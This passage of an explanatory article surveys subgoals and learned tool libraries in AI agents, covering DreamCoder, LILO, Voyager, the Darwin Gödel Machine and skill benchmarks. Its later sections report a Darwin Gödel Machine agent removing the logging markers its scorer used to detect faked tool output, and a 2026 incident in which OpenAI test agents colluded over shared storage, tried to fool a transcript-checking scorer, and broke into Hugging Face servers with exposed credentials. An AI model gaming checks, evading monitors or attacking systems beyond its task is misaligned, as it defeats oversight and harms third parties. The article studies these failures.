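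Their test requires someone to already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. An operator can therefore use it to check where an agent's knowledge is sound, but not to discover facts about the world that only the agent has learned. The agents in the maze also planned with an explicit model that the researchers had given them, so the experiment did not require finding one hidden in a neural network.

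Neither theorem proves that an agent uses its model to plan, or that it represents any subgoals. An extracted model could still help an operator who knows the agent's goal to predict its subgoals, just as the corridor's layout helped predict that the key would be a subgoal.

### Subgoals that operators can read but the agent does not write

Researchers have long hoped that hierarchical agents would be easier to understand. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose decisions are "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which are much easier for people to follow than the forces at its joints. With the metacontroller, an operator could similarly watch the gate to see when the agent changes its subgoal, and read the code to see what the new one is. Internal RL doesn't change the frozen model or the part that turns codes into controllers, so a code that meant "go to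 blue" before training should still mean that afterwards.

The codes have no labels, though, so Kobayashi and colleagues learned which ones led to blue by watching where the ant went. A policy trained on a new task may use codes that nobody has examined. Someone could check every code in a world with four colours, but this would be much harder for an agent that writes software or runs a business.

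Internal RL would also make a language model's subgoals harder for operators to see. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model tries out different words, and operators can read at least some of its intermediate aims in its chain of thought. With internal RL, the model instead tries out different codes, choosing between them before it produces a word. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest language-model reasoning as a particularly promising next use, but they have not tested it. If internal RL works as well there as in the grid, developers will have a strong incentive to train models to choose their subgoals in a form that nobody can read without special tools.

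The alternative is to make the agent write its subgoals down. *HiPER* (2026) does this by prompting a language model to state, on every turn, whether it is keeping its subgoal, what the subgoal is, and what it will do next. The old collapse can still happen with written subgoals. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models with *HiPER* on text-based household tasks and a simulated online shop. By the end, on 55 percent of turns in the household tasks and 60 percent in the shop, the agents were replacing a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. In one run, a program could no longer parse most of the agent's decisions about when to switch. An operator who read every subgoal might still not know what the agent would be doing two turns later.

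Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues added a small penalty for dropping a subgoal after one turn or keeping it for too long. Subgoals then lasted about four turns on average in the household tasks. The success rate of a model with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 83.3 to 91.4 percent in those tasks and from 61.4 to 69.3 percent in the shop. The size of the gain is uncertain because each method was run only three times, but the more stable written subgoals evidently did not make these agents perform worse.

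## DreamCoder and other programs that build their own libraries

A language-model agent can write its subgoals in words, and a system that writes programs can store its subgoals as code. *Program synthesis* is the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification, which is often a few examples. A synthesiser shown that "Alan Turing" should become "A.T." should find a program that also turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". Microsoft Excel includes software that does this.

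The simplest way to find such a program is to try candidates one by one until one fits the examples. The number of candidates grows exponentially with program length, so designers usually write a set of useful functions by hand for each kind of task. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong et al., 2020) describes a system that builds these functions itself.

### One cycle of DreamCoder

DreamCoder starts with a basic programming language and typically 100 to 200 tasks. It then repeats a cycle of three phases named after waking and sleeping.

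In the waking phase, DreamCoder tries to solve tasks with its current library. A neural network takes the examples for a task and estimates which functions the solution is likely to need. DreamCoder then tries programs in order of estimated probability until time runs out, and keeps up to five that solve the task.

In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for code that its solutions share and turns it into new functions. Two solutions may use the same method even if little of their text matches. For example, DreamCoder found one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. To compare them, it considers equivalent ways of writing each program. There are about 10¹⁴ in this case, but it stores them compactly enough to search in minutes. One version of each program contains the same fragment, which applies a given operation to every item in a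 list. DreamCoder adds this fragment to its library as a function, which programmers call "map".

In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains the network that guides its search. A few hundred tasks are too few to train it, so DreamCoder invents more by combining library functions at random and running the resulting programs to see what they do. It then trains the network on solutions to both the invented and the real tasks. A better library produces more varied practice tasks, and a better network helps DreamCoder solve more real tasks, which gives the next abstraction phase more code to work with.

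### When a function is worth storing

Storing a fragment saves space only if the fragment recurs. If a ten-symbol fragment appears five times in DreamCoder's solutions, writing it out each time takes 50 symbols, while storing it once and calling it with 3 symbols each time takes 10 + 5 × 3 = 25. Storing the fragment takes more space if it appears only once (13 symbols instead of 10), but less if it appears twice (16 instead of 20).

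*Program-Synthesis-Driven Autodesign of Universal Unitary Operators* (2026), which applies DreamCoder to matrix decomposition, gives this rule as a formula. The best new function f is the one that minimises

cost(f) + Σ cost(pᵢ′)

where pᵢ′ is the i-th program rewritten to use f.

DreamCoder itself measures the length of a program by how improbable it is. A library L defines P(p | L), the probability of producing program p by picking functions from the library at random, and longer programs are less probable. In simplified form, the objective that Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) give in the later, conference version of *DreamCoder* is to minimise

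λ Σ size(f) + k − Σ log P(pₓ | L)

The first sum covers the functions in the library, and λ sets how heavily their size counts. The library has k adjustable weights, which control how often each function is picked. The last sum covers the solved tasks, and pₓ is the best way to write the solution to task x using the library.

The last sum also discourages adding unneeded functions to the library. Picking one of ten equally likely symbols takes 3.32 bits, and picking one of eleven takes 3.46. Each new function therefore slightly increases the bits needed for every other choice in every program, and it has to shorten the programs enough to make up for this.

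The same trade-off affects the search. Its difficulty is roughly the number of plausible functions at each step raised to the power of the program's length. A system that has 10 starting functions and needs 32 calls to solve a task has 10³² programs to consider. If it learns 20 more functions and can then solve the task with five calls, it has 30⁵, or about 24 million.

### What DreamCoder learned

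DreamCoder worked on 218 list-processing problems, half of them held back for testing, and added about 20 functions to its library. It first learned a function that filters a list, then used it to build one that finds the largest number, and then used that one to build a function that finds the nth largest. After six cycles, it could sort a list with five function calls, by getting the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The same program takes 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

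On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7 percent within ten minutes before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards. With the competition's larger computing budget, it solved 84.3 percent, while the best entrant solved 82.4 percent. The competition supplied a different hand-made set of functions for each problem, but DreamCoder used a single library that it had learned from other tasks.

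DreamCoder's drawing task was to write programs that move a pen to reproduce a picture. Its library came to include functions for polygons, circles and spirals, and one that takes any drawing program and repeats it around a centre. In a similar task, it wrote programs that direct a simulated hand to build towers of blocks, and it learned functions for arches, staircases and bridges. Ellis and colleagues compare these functions to options, the reusable skills that researchers have struggled to get reinforcement-learning agents to form.

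DreamCoder also had to find 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. After eight cycles, it had found 93 percent of them. Unlike the text-editing result, this figure does not measure performance on new problems. DreamCoder first built basic vector operations, then a general inverse-square law that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force.

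To find out which parts mattered, Ellis and colleagues removed either the abstraction phase or the dreaming phase. They also tested versions that stored whole solutions without looking for shared parts. The full system solved the most held-out problems in every domain they compared. In drawing and tower-building, it solved nearly 100 percent, while no alternative passed 60 percent. This is good evidence that the learned functions helped DreamCoder solve problems it had not seen.

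DreamCoder's designers still strongly influenced what it learned through their choice of tasks. Ellis and colleagues say that the tasks must range from easy to hard and that the same functions must be useful throughout. A collection of easy list problems and hard graph problems would not work, because functions learned from the lists would not help with the graphs.

### Stitch and LILO

Comparing so many rewritten programs takes a great deal of time and memory. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduced a faster method called Stitch, which builds a new function directly by starting with a blank and filling it in piece by piece. Their example uses three short programs containing the expressions

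3 + (2 + 4) × 2
3 + 4 × (3 + x)
3 + x × (2 + 1)

The unfinished function "3 + ?" fits in four places, since the second expression also contains 3 + x. If each number, variable and operation counts as one symbol, the expressions in those places have 24 symbols in total. Filling in the blank can't save more than 24 symbols, because it can't add places where the function fits. If Stitch has already found a function that saves more, it can discard every function that starts with "3 + ?" without checking them individually. The best function in this example is 3 + a × b, which fits in three places.

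Stitch is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, uses about a hundredth of the memory, and compresses programs about as well. But it numbers the functions it creates instead of naming them, which is a problem for both people and language models.

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combines Stitch with a language model that proposes solutions. After Stitch extracts the functions, a second language model writes a name and description for each one, based on examples of its use. For instance, Stitch found a function that matches a, e, i, o or u and labelled it "fn_42". The language model named it "vowel_regex", and LILO could then express a consonant as anything that is not a vowel.

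Grand and colleagues tested LILO on harder versions of some of DreamCoder's domains. These are the average percentages of test tasks solved over three runs:

| | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and ordinary search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

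Comparing the third and fourth rows is the fairest test of the library. They differ clearly only in drawing, where LILO's results also varied widely between runs. When Grand and colleagues turned off the ordinary search, the library made results worse. On text editing, giving the language model unnamed functions reduced its score from 76.1 to 53.2 percent, and naming the functions raised it only to 62.9 percent.

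The library helped much more when the search didn't use a language model. Such a search solved 0.9 percent of the drawing tasks with only the starting functions, 30.6 percent with DreamCoder's library and 41.1 percent with LILO's. A likely reason is that a language model has already learned concepts such as "vowel", which a search without one has to build from single letters.

### Two libraries that were hardly used

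Other researchers let language models write the library entries, without a separate compression step. For two systems of this kind, researchers reported better results in mathematics and credited the libraries. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, which are small proved results for use in larger proofs. TroVE writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions and stores useful functions.

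Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked how often these systems used anything from their libraries more than once. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts that led to a successful proof. Only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in two. The researchers also searched for lemmas by name alone, in case the model had changed the text, and found six that recurred.

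After 3,201 questions, TroVE's final libraries contained 15 functions. Correct solutions reused two of them, a perfect-square checker and a prime checker, three times in total.

The researchers then prevented reuse. They gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, and it solved only one fewer problem in a sample of 12. TroVE normally makes 15 attempts at each question, five of which use the library, and picks the most common answer. When the researchers replaced those five with attempts that could not use the library, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested. In number theory, it rose from 25.8 to 29.0 percent.

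These tests were small, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge, and do not prove that the systems are incapable of reuse. The questions may have had too little in common, apart from operations that Python's standard libraries already provide.

### Equal budgets

In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si ran LEGO-Prover with three newer models and found no lemma that appeared word for word in more than one of 273 successful proofs. They did find lemmas copied with small changes within single problems, but no sign that the same lemma was adapted for several problems.

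Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as an attempt by a simpler system without a library, and 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. When both systems had the same budget, LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared. With GPT-4o mini, the only model tested on the full set of problems, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5 percent and the simpler system solved 35.9 percent.

TroVE's advantage had a similar cause. Its creators reported 20 percent accuracy, against 12 percent for the same model without a library. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the model without a library the same 15 attempts per question as TroVE, and it reached 24 percent. They also corrected an error in how TroVE picked its answer, which raised TroVE's accuracy to 25 percent. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

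None of this undermines DreamCoder's results, since it did much worse without its library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues even recommend compression like LILO's. But a learned library may not be the best use of computing power. Sesterhenn and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning a language model and sampling from it repeatedly did significantly better than LILO.

### Evidence of reuse in 2026

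Xujie Si, who co-wrote *Library Learning Doesn't* and its follow-up on LEGO-Prover, is also an author of the strongest reply to them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DreamProver*, adapted DreamCoder's cycle to theorem proving with language models. Their system groups similar intermediate results, asks a model for more general lemmas that cover each group, and discards the lemmas it uses least. Each library stays below 100 lemmas, so all of it fits in the prompt. They built the libraries from training problems and counted how often the lemmas appeared in proofs of new theorems:

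| | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Theorems proved | Proofs using the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 104 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 37 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 18 |

The lemmas carried over to new problems, but not all were widely useful. In number theory, 29 lemmas accounted for 37 uses, so at least 21 of them helped with only one test theorem.

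The library also seems to have caused much of the improvement. Without it, the system proved 55 of the inequalities instead of 104. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the step that groups similar results, the library became so large that the system proved only 53, slightly fewer than with no library. DreamProver also used about half as many output tokens per test problem as the best competing system, so extra computation during testing cannot explain its lead. This comparison excludes the computation used to build the library.

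*VeriBase* (2026) describes a library of code and theorems for writing programs with proofs that they are correct. Of 661 successful solutions, at least 117 used stored code and at least 173 used stored theorems. In *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026), a system that shared one library across problems did better than a version with a separate library for each problem, the opposite of what the LEGO-Prover test would suggest. Language models can therefore build libraries that they reuse, but a higher score alone does not show that they have done so.

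### What a reader of the library can predict

Finding a subgoal inside the Sokoban network took probes and a good guess about what to look for. In DreamCoder, a person can read the function that finds the nth largest number, run it on any list, and delete it to see which tasks the system can no longer solve. The function does nothing until a program calls it, so storing it doesn't make the system pursue large numbers for their own sake. At most, the search network may learn to try the function more often.

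Understanding what a function is for can be harder. Ellis and colleagues describe DreamCoder's libraries as interpretable, while Grand and colleagues point out that reading them takes knowledge of the domain and of lambda calculus, the notation DreamCoder writes in. LILO's names and descriptions help, but some are wrong. For example, LILO described a function for drawing polygons as doubling the length of a side, when the length stays constant. An operator who read only the description would have been misled, though running the function would have revealed the mistake.

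Someone who knows a domain can often predict which concepts a library will contain. A programmer would expect list-processing tasks to produce functions like "map" and "filter". Separate runs also tend to produce the same concepts. In *SEAR* (2026), where language-model agents write skills for robots, independent runs did this under different names.

How the system will combine its functions is less predictable. DreamCoder sorted lists by searching the list again for each successive number, which few programmers would do because it is slow. Its objective rewards short programs regardless of how long they take to run, so the method's slowness did not count against it. In *VeriBase*, a function for finding the largest number in a list came from a task about how many people are in a waiting room. The system later used it to work out how much a set of intervals can cover after one is removed.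 Someone who checked the function when it was first stored could have confirmed that it worked, but would have had little reason to expect it to be used on intervals.

Operators also need to recheck a library if the system keeps changing it. LILO rebuilds its library from the starting functions in every cycle, so a function an operator approved may be gone in the next one. An operator without time to check everything could start with the functions the system calls most. In *SEAR*, a tenth of the skills accounted for 40 to 68 percent of all uses.

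## Language-model agents that write and keep their own tools

DreamCoder had to discover how to filter a list. A language model has already learned this from human code, so an agent built on one can often write a working program straight away and save it for later. Researchers usually call such a saved procedure a *skill*. It may be a program, a page of written instructions, or a folder with both.

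*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy, a condition for when it stops, and an interface through which other programs can call it by name. The first three correspond to the parts of an option. Unlike learned options, which tended to disappear during training, a skill stays in its folder until someone or something deletes it.

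### How Voyager built a library in Minecraft

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs. The game sets no goal, but players usually gather materials and make better tools, moving from wood to stone, iron and then diamond. The agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4 without further training, so almost everything it learns has to go into its library of saved programs.

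In each round, GPT-4 proposes a task after receiving a description of the agent's surroundings and possessions, a list of the tasks it has completed or failed, and an instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible. Suppose it proposes making a stone shovel. GPT-4 writes a program to do this, the game runs it, and a message shows that the agent is two sticks short. GPT-4 then adds a step to make sticks. A second copy of GPT-4 checks the agent's possessions to judge whether the task is complete, and gives advice if it is not. After four failed attempts, the agent moves on to another task.

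If the program succeeds, Voyager saves it with a short description. It also converts the description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new task, Voyager drafts a rough plan, finds the five saved programs whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the plan, and puts them in GPT-4's prompt. The new program can then call the old ones. The prompt encouraged this reuse by telling GPT-4 to write generic functions that later programs could build on.

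Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as competing agents. Wang and colleagues also counted the rounds each agent needed to make its first tool from each material, averaged over three runs:

| | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

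AutoGPT is an agent program that splits a goal into subgoals but keeps no library. Voyager, which keeps one, made its first wooden tool about 15 times as fast as AutoGPT, but it was nearly as fast without its library. The library started to help when later tasks built on earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues then emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and asked for four unfamiliar items, such as a compass and a golden sword. With the library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without it, Voyager failed once and needed 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. There were only three attempts per item, but AutoGPT's improvement is hard to explain by anything except the stored programs.

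Anyone who knows Minecraft could have predicted most of these skills, because the game's rules determine what is needed to make an iron tool. The order in which Voyager learns them is harder to predict because it depends on where the agent is. In a desert, collecting sand and cactus is a more sensible first task than mining iron. GPT-4 also got some of the rules wrong, and at one point proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game.

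### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Voyager's programs acted on a game, while the coding agents described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) modify their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and tests the result.

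The system starts with a single agent, made up of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool that runs commands, and a tool that views or replaces whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

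On SWE-bench, a set of problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0 percent, up from 20.0 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. The lower score on the full set is unsurprising, since the agent that scores highest on 50 tasks has probably been a little lucky on them.

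The agents built one tool for viewing specific lines of a file and another for replacing specific text. They also began to make several attempts at each task and ask a model to choose the best one. The model's weights never changed, so the improvement came from the code around it. Much of the improvement carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5 percent with the new code, while OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23.0 to 33.0 percent.

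As with TroVE, some of this gain may reflect extra computation instead of better tools, because several attempts cost more than one.

The improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write all the changes, progress soon levelled off. Progress also suffered when the system kept only the latest version of the agent, with no archive of earlier ones.

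A programmer who saw the original editing tool could have guessed that the agents would build a more precise one. Guessing which design would work would have been harder, because different versions of the same feature performed very differently. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so someone judging by scores alone might have rejected changes that later proved useful.

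Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault in its agents. Language models sometimes write text that looks like a tool's output, such as a report that all tests have passed, without having run the tool. The scoring program detected this using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the code that logged these markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Its score improved because the scoring program could no longer detect the fault, even though the fault remained.

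This is reward hacking, and it was possible because the markers were in code that the agent could edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the procedure that selects agents and manages the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while it works. Operators therefore have little chance to inspect a tool before the agent uses it.

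### Why self-written skills helped in one case and not another

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how skills affected seven pairings of a language model with an agent program on 84 tasks from fields such as healthcare, finance and manufacturing. Skills that people had selected and reviewed raised the average success rate from 24.3 to 40.6 percent. When five of the pairings wrote their own skills before trying the tasks, their average fell from 22.3 to 21.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 percentage points, while GPT-5.2 lost 5.6.

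Automatic checks are the most obvious reason that Voyager's self-written skills helped and those in *SkillsBench* did not. Voyager saved a program only after running it in the game and checking the outcome. In the *SkillsBench* test, the model wrote its advice before attempting the task, so it recorded only what it already knew and could not find out whether the advice worked. Some of the advice was too vague to be useful, such as a suggestion to process the data with pandas, a common Python package.

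Neither study tests this explanation directly. When Wang and colleagues removed Voyager's checking step, it found 73 percent fewer items. However, that step also tells the agent when to move on to another task, so the drop may not be due to bad programs entering the library. Voyager also reused its skills on many later tasks, while the models in *SkillsBench* wrote theirs for one task at a time.

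A later version of *SkillsBench* (2026) used newer models and split the work between two sessions. In the first, an agent wrote skills without solving the task. In the second, a fresh agent tried to solve the task with those skills. These are the percentages of 87 tasks solved:

| | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
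| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The loss is now 8 to 12 points, but bad advice explains only part of it. The researchers closely read a few runs from tasks chosen because the conditions gave very different results. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the skills. In one Claude Code run, the first agent produced a correct 3D file while preparing its skill, but left it in a temporary folder because its instructions prohibited solving the task. The run ended before the second agent produced anything.

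Some skills misled the agents that read them. One contained a warning that a 3D scan used millimetres and a script that converted the units. A second agent ran the script without questioning it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Even this example is debatable, because the researchers later changed the test to also accept millimetres. The clearest success was hardly a skill, because it listed the exact parts of a web application that the test would inspect.

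If the agents mostly ignored their skills, the content of those skills cannot explain most of the loss, and the researchers do not identify another cause. Their results are better evidence that this method of producing skills fails than that models cannot write good skills.

Newer work supports the emphasis on checks. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviewed 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, and found repeated evidence that it matters how a system checks skills before storing them and repairs them afterwards. Li also warns that an agent may use its skills often without benefiting from them. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which someone had picked the right skill for the task. It proposes a test comparing such skills with ones that agents choose from an installed library, but so far describes only the design.

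### What EvolveTool-Bench found in the libraries

A check can also be too narrow. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, introduced EvolveTool-Bench, which tests the stored tools separately from the tasks that the agent completes with them. The agent works through 11 tasks in a fixed order and keeps its library from one task to the next:

| Type of task | Number | What it tests |
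|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Using the tools supplied at the start |
| Gap | 2 | Solving a problem that needs a new tool |
| Variant | 2 | Reusing an earlier tool on a similar problem |
| Composition | 1 | Combining several tools |
| Regression | 1 | Repeating an earlier kind of task after the library has changed |
| Adversarial | 2 | Handling unusual or faulty inputs |

For example, an agent might write a decoder for an unfamiliar file format in a gap task, then need it again in a variant task and need to combine it with another tool in the composition task. The regression task tests whether the agent can still decode the format after adding to or changing its library.

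Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with five ways of managing a tool library. An agent that never created tools solved 33.7 percent of the graded tasks. One that created 114 tools without checking them solved 35.8 percent. The other three solved between 28.7 and 33.2 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to detect differences below about 8 percentage points. Agents that reused a tool failed the task about two times in three, but so did the agent that had only the supplied tools, so the tasks were probably hard. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy do not report separate success rates for combination and regression.

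They then repeated the runs, saved every tool and tried each one on 10 to 22 inputs the agent had never seen. Of 222 tools, 215 gave no correct answers. Tools written by people passed all of the tests, so the tests were not impossible. One of Haiku's own tools, which checks whether records follow a set of rules, also passed every test in all three runs.

The agents could still complete a third of their tasks because the check during a session covers only the answer to the current task. For example, an agent might write a date converter that always reads the first number as the day. The converter works for European dates such as 25/12/2026 but fails for American ones such as 12/25/2026. If the current task has only European dates, the agent passes and saves a faulty tool. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found an extreme case with a larger model, Claude Sonnet, which completed 95 percent of a session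 with the help of a decoder that later failed on every unseen input.

The figure of 215 may exaggerate how bad the tools were. A tool fitted too closely to one example should still get some new inputs right, but these got none. One failing tool from the Sonnet runs computes a standard security code using Python's own libraries. Such a tool is unlikely to be wrong every time unless the test used a different input or output format. Many of the other failures could have the same cause. A wrong interface would still cause problems for any later program that relied on the tool, but it would be much easier to fix than faulty logic.

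The result comes mainly from one small model, and some of Sonnet's tools passed half of their tests. Still, an operator should not infer from a good task score that the library is sound.

### Whether libraries ratchet towards danger

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that tool libraries gain capabilities and almost never lose them. In their account, a system keeps the tools that help it complete tasks and has no reason to remove a tool just because it could do harm. A tool that asks for permission or checks its inputs takes extra time, so a system that scores only speed and success will tend to replace it with one that skips these steps. Later versions of the agent inherit the resulting library.

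Agents can then combine their tools in unsafe ways. A tool that reads files may be safe by itself, and so may one that sends emails, but an agent with both can send a confidential file to a stranger. A library of 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, and one of 200 has 19,900, before counting longer chains. Nobody can test them all, so Lin and colleagues conclude that some unsafe behaviour will always escape testing.

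They also argue that small losses accumulate. If each generation of an agent complies with its safety rules 1 percent less than the one before, compliance after 50 generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent of its original level. But the 1 percent is assumed rather than measured. An agent could also lose nothing in most generations, or regain lost compliance when an operator corrects it.

Tool libraries do not always grow. DreamProver discards the lemmas it uses least, and LILO rebuilds its library in every cycle. An operator can also delete a tool from a folder, which is much easier than removing a skill from a network's weights. Larger libraries do not always make an agent more capable. Li reports that agents can become worse at finding the right skill as a library grows. In the later version of *SkillsBench*, curated skills raised scores by 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three skills,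 and by 10 points on tasks with four or more. Those were different tasks, so the number of skills may not be the cause. Still, a system that selects for performance could well have a reason to shrink its library.

Such a system would remove useless tools but keep those that are both useful and dangerous, which are the ones the argument is about. It might even remove a safety check first, since a check that blocks a few actions can look like a tool that makes the agent fail. This narrower version of the argument seems right to the extent that nobody scores safety.

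Parts of it already have evidence behind them. The example of files and emails shows that harmless tools can combine into a harmful one because of what the tools do. Lin and colleagues predict that a system that can modify its own safeguards will disable them, and an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did disable a check inside its own code. But that agent was trying to raise its score on the fault that the check measured, and Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents that the system produced.

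The ratchet as a whole remains a conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to run an agent for many generations without an attacker, record what the agent could do with its library at each stage, and see whether dangerous combinations built up faster than ordinary pruning removed them. They would also have to check that the tools worked, because if most were as unreliable as those in EvolveTool-Bench, the number of possible combinations would greatly overstate what the agent could do.

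## OpenAI agents that turned from solving a test to fooling its scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They were supposed to be solving test problems, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. They came to do so through a chain of subgoals, most of which made some sense given the one before.

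Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August, one of them written by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

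Both reports rely heavily on the agents' chains of thought. In this account, an agent "believed" or "wanted" something if it wrote so in its reasoning. The words imply nothing about whether it has a mind. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of this and similar incidents, follows the same convention.

### From an impossible task to another company's servers

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes two checks. The agent must submit the right flag, and a second AI model then reads the transcript of the agent's actions to judge whether it used the intended flaw.

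The designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the flaw does not give an attacker enough access to reach the flag. One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, worked for hours before concluding that the flaw in its task could never reveal anything, because the program discarded the relevant data.

By then PHASEONE10841 was already looking for another way to pass. The agents downloaded software through Artifactory, a shared storage service, where PHASEONE10841 had noticed traces of other agents. It left a note asking for ideas. Within an hour, another agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. A third agent, which had properly captured the flag for a solvable task, confirmed that the method gave the same answer.

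The agents could have submitted their flags at this point, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a model to check their transcripts. They reasoned that this model would look for where the flag first appeared and fail any agent that had not captured it through the intended flaw. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned".

So the agents acquired a new subgoal of making the scorer accept a flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents worked on this. Some tried to replace the impossible programs with solvable ones, some tried to make their transcripts look legitimate, and others tried to interfere with the scoring. Knowing how the scorer worked would make all of this easier.

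While looking for clues, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at a similar test, and it asked whether anyone had login details. On 10 July, an agent found working ones that users had left exposed on the internet. The next morning, the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

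They found little that helped with the scorer. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI's version of the scorer never read the transcripts. Any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag they had worked out on the first night, and everything they did afterwards was an attempt to get past a check that did not exist. They could not find this out beforehand, because an agent could test the scorer only by submitting, which ended its run. The agents were like an agent in the corridor that keeps fetching the key because it has not learned that the lock is gone. A statement from OpenAI, quoted in the newsletter EHO Musings, calls this "a failed metagame".

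### How notes turned into cooperation

The agents' habit of leaving notes had begun two months earlier. On 8 May, during training, an agent needed files from the internet that it could not reach. It tried to get out through Artifactory, failed, and happened to leave a file behind. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a message: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Others found such notes the next day and started adding their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login details for the storage, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

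OpenAI erased this first board in early July when it rebuilt the storage after an outage. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents had started two new boards. One of them grew quickly. Three hours after PHASEONE10841's first note, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

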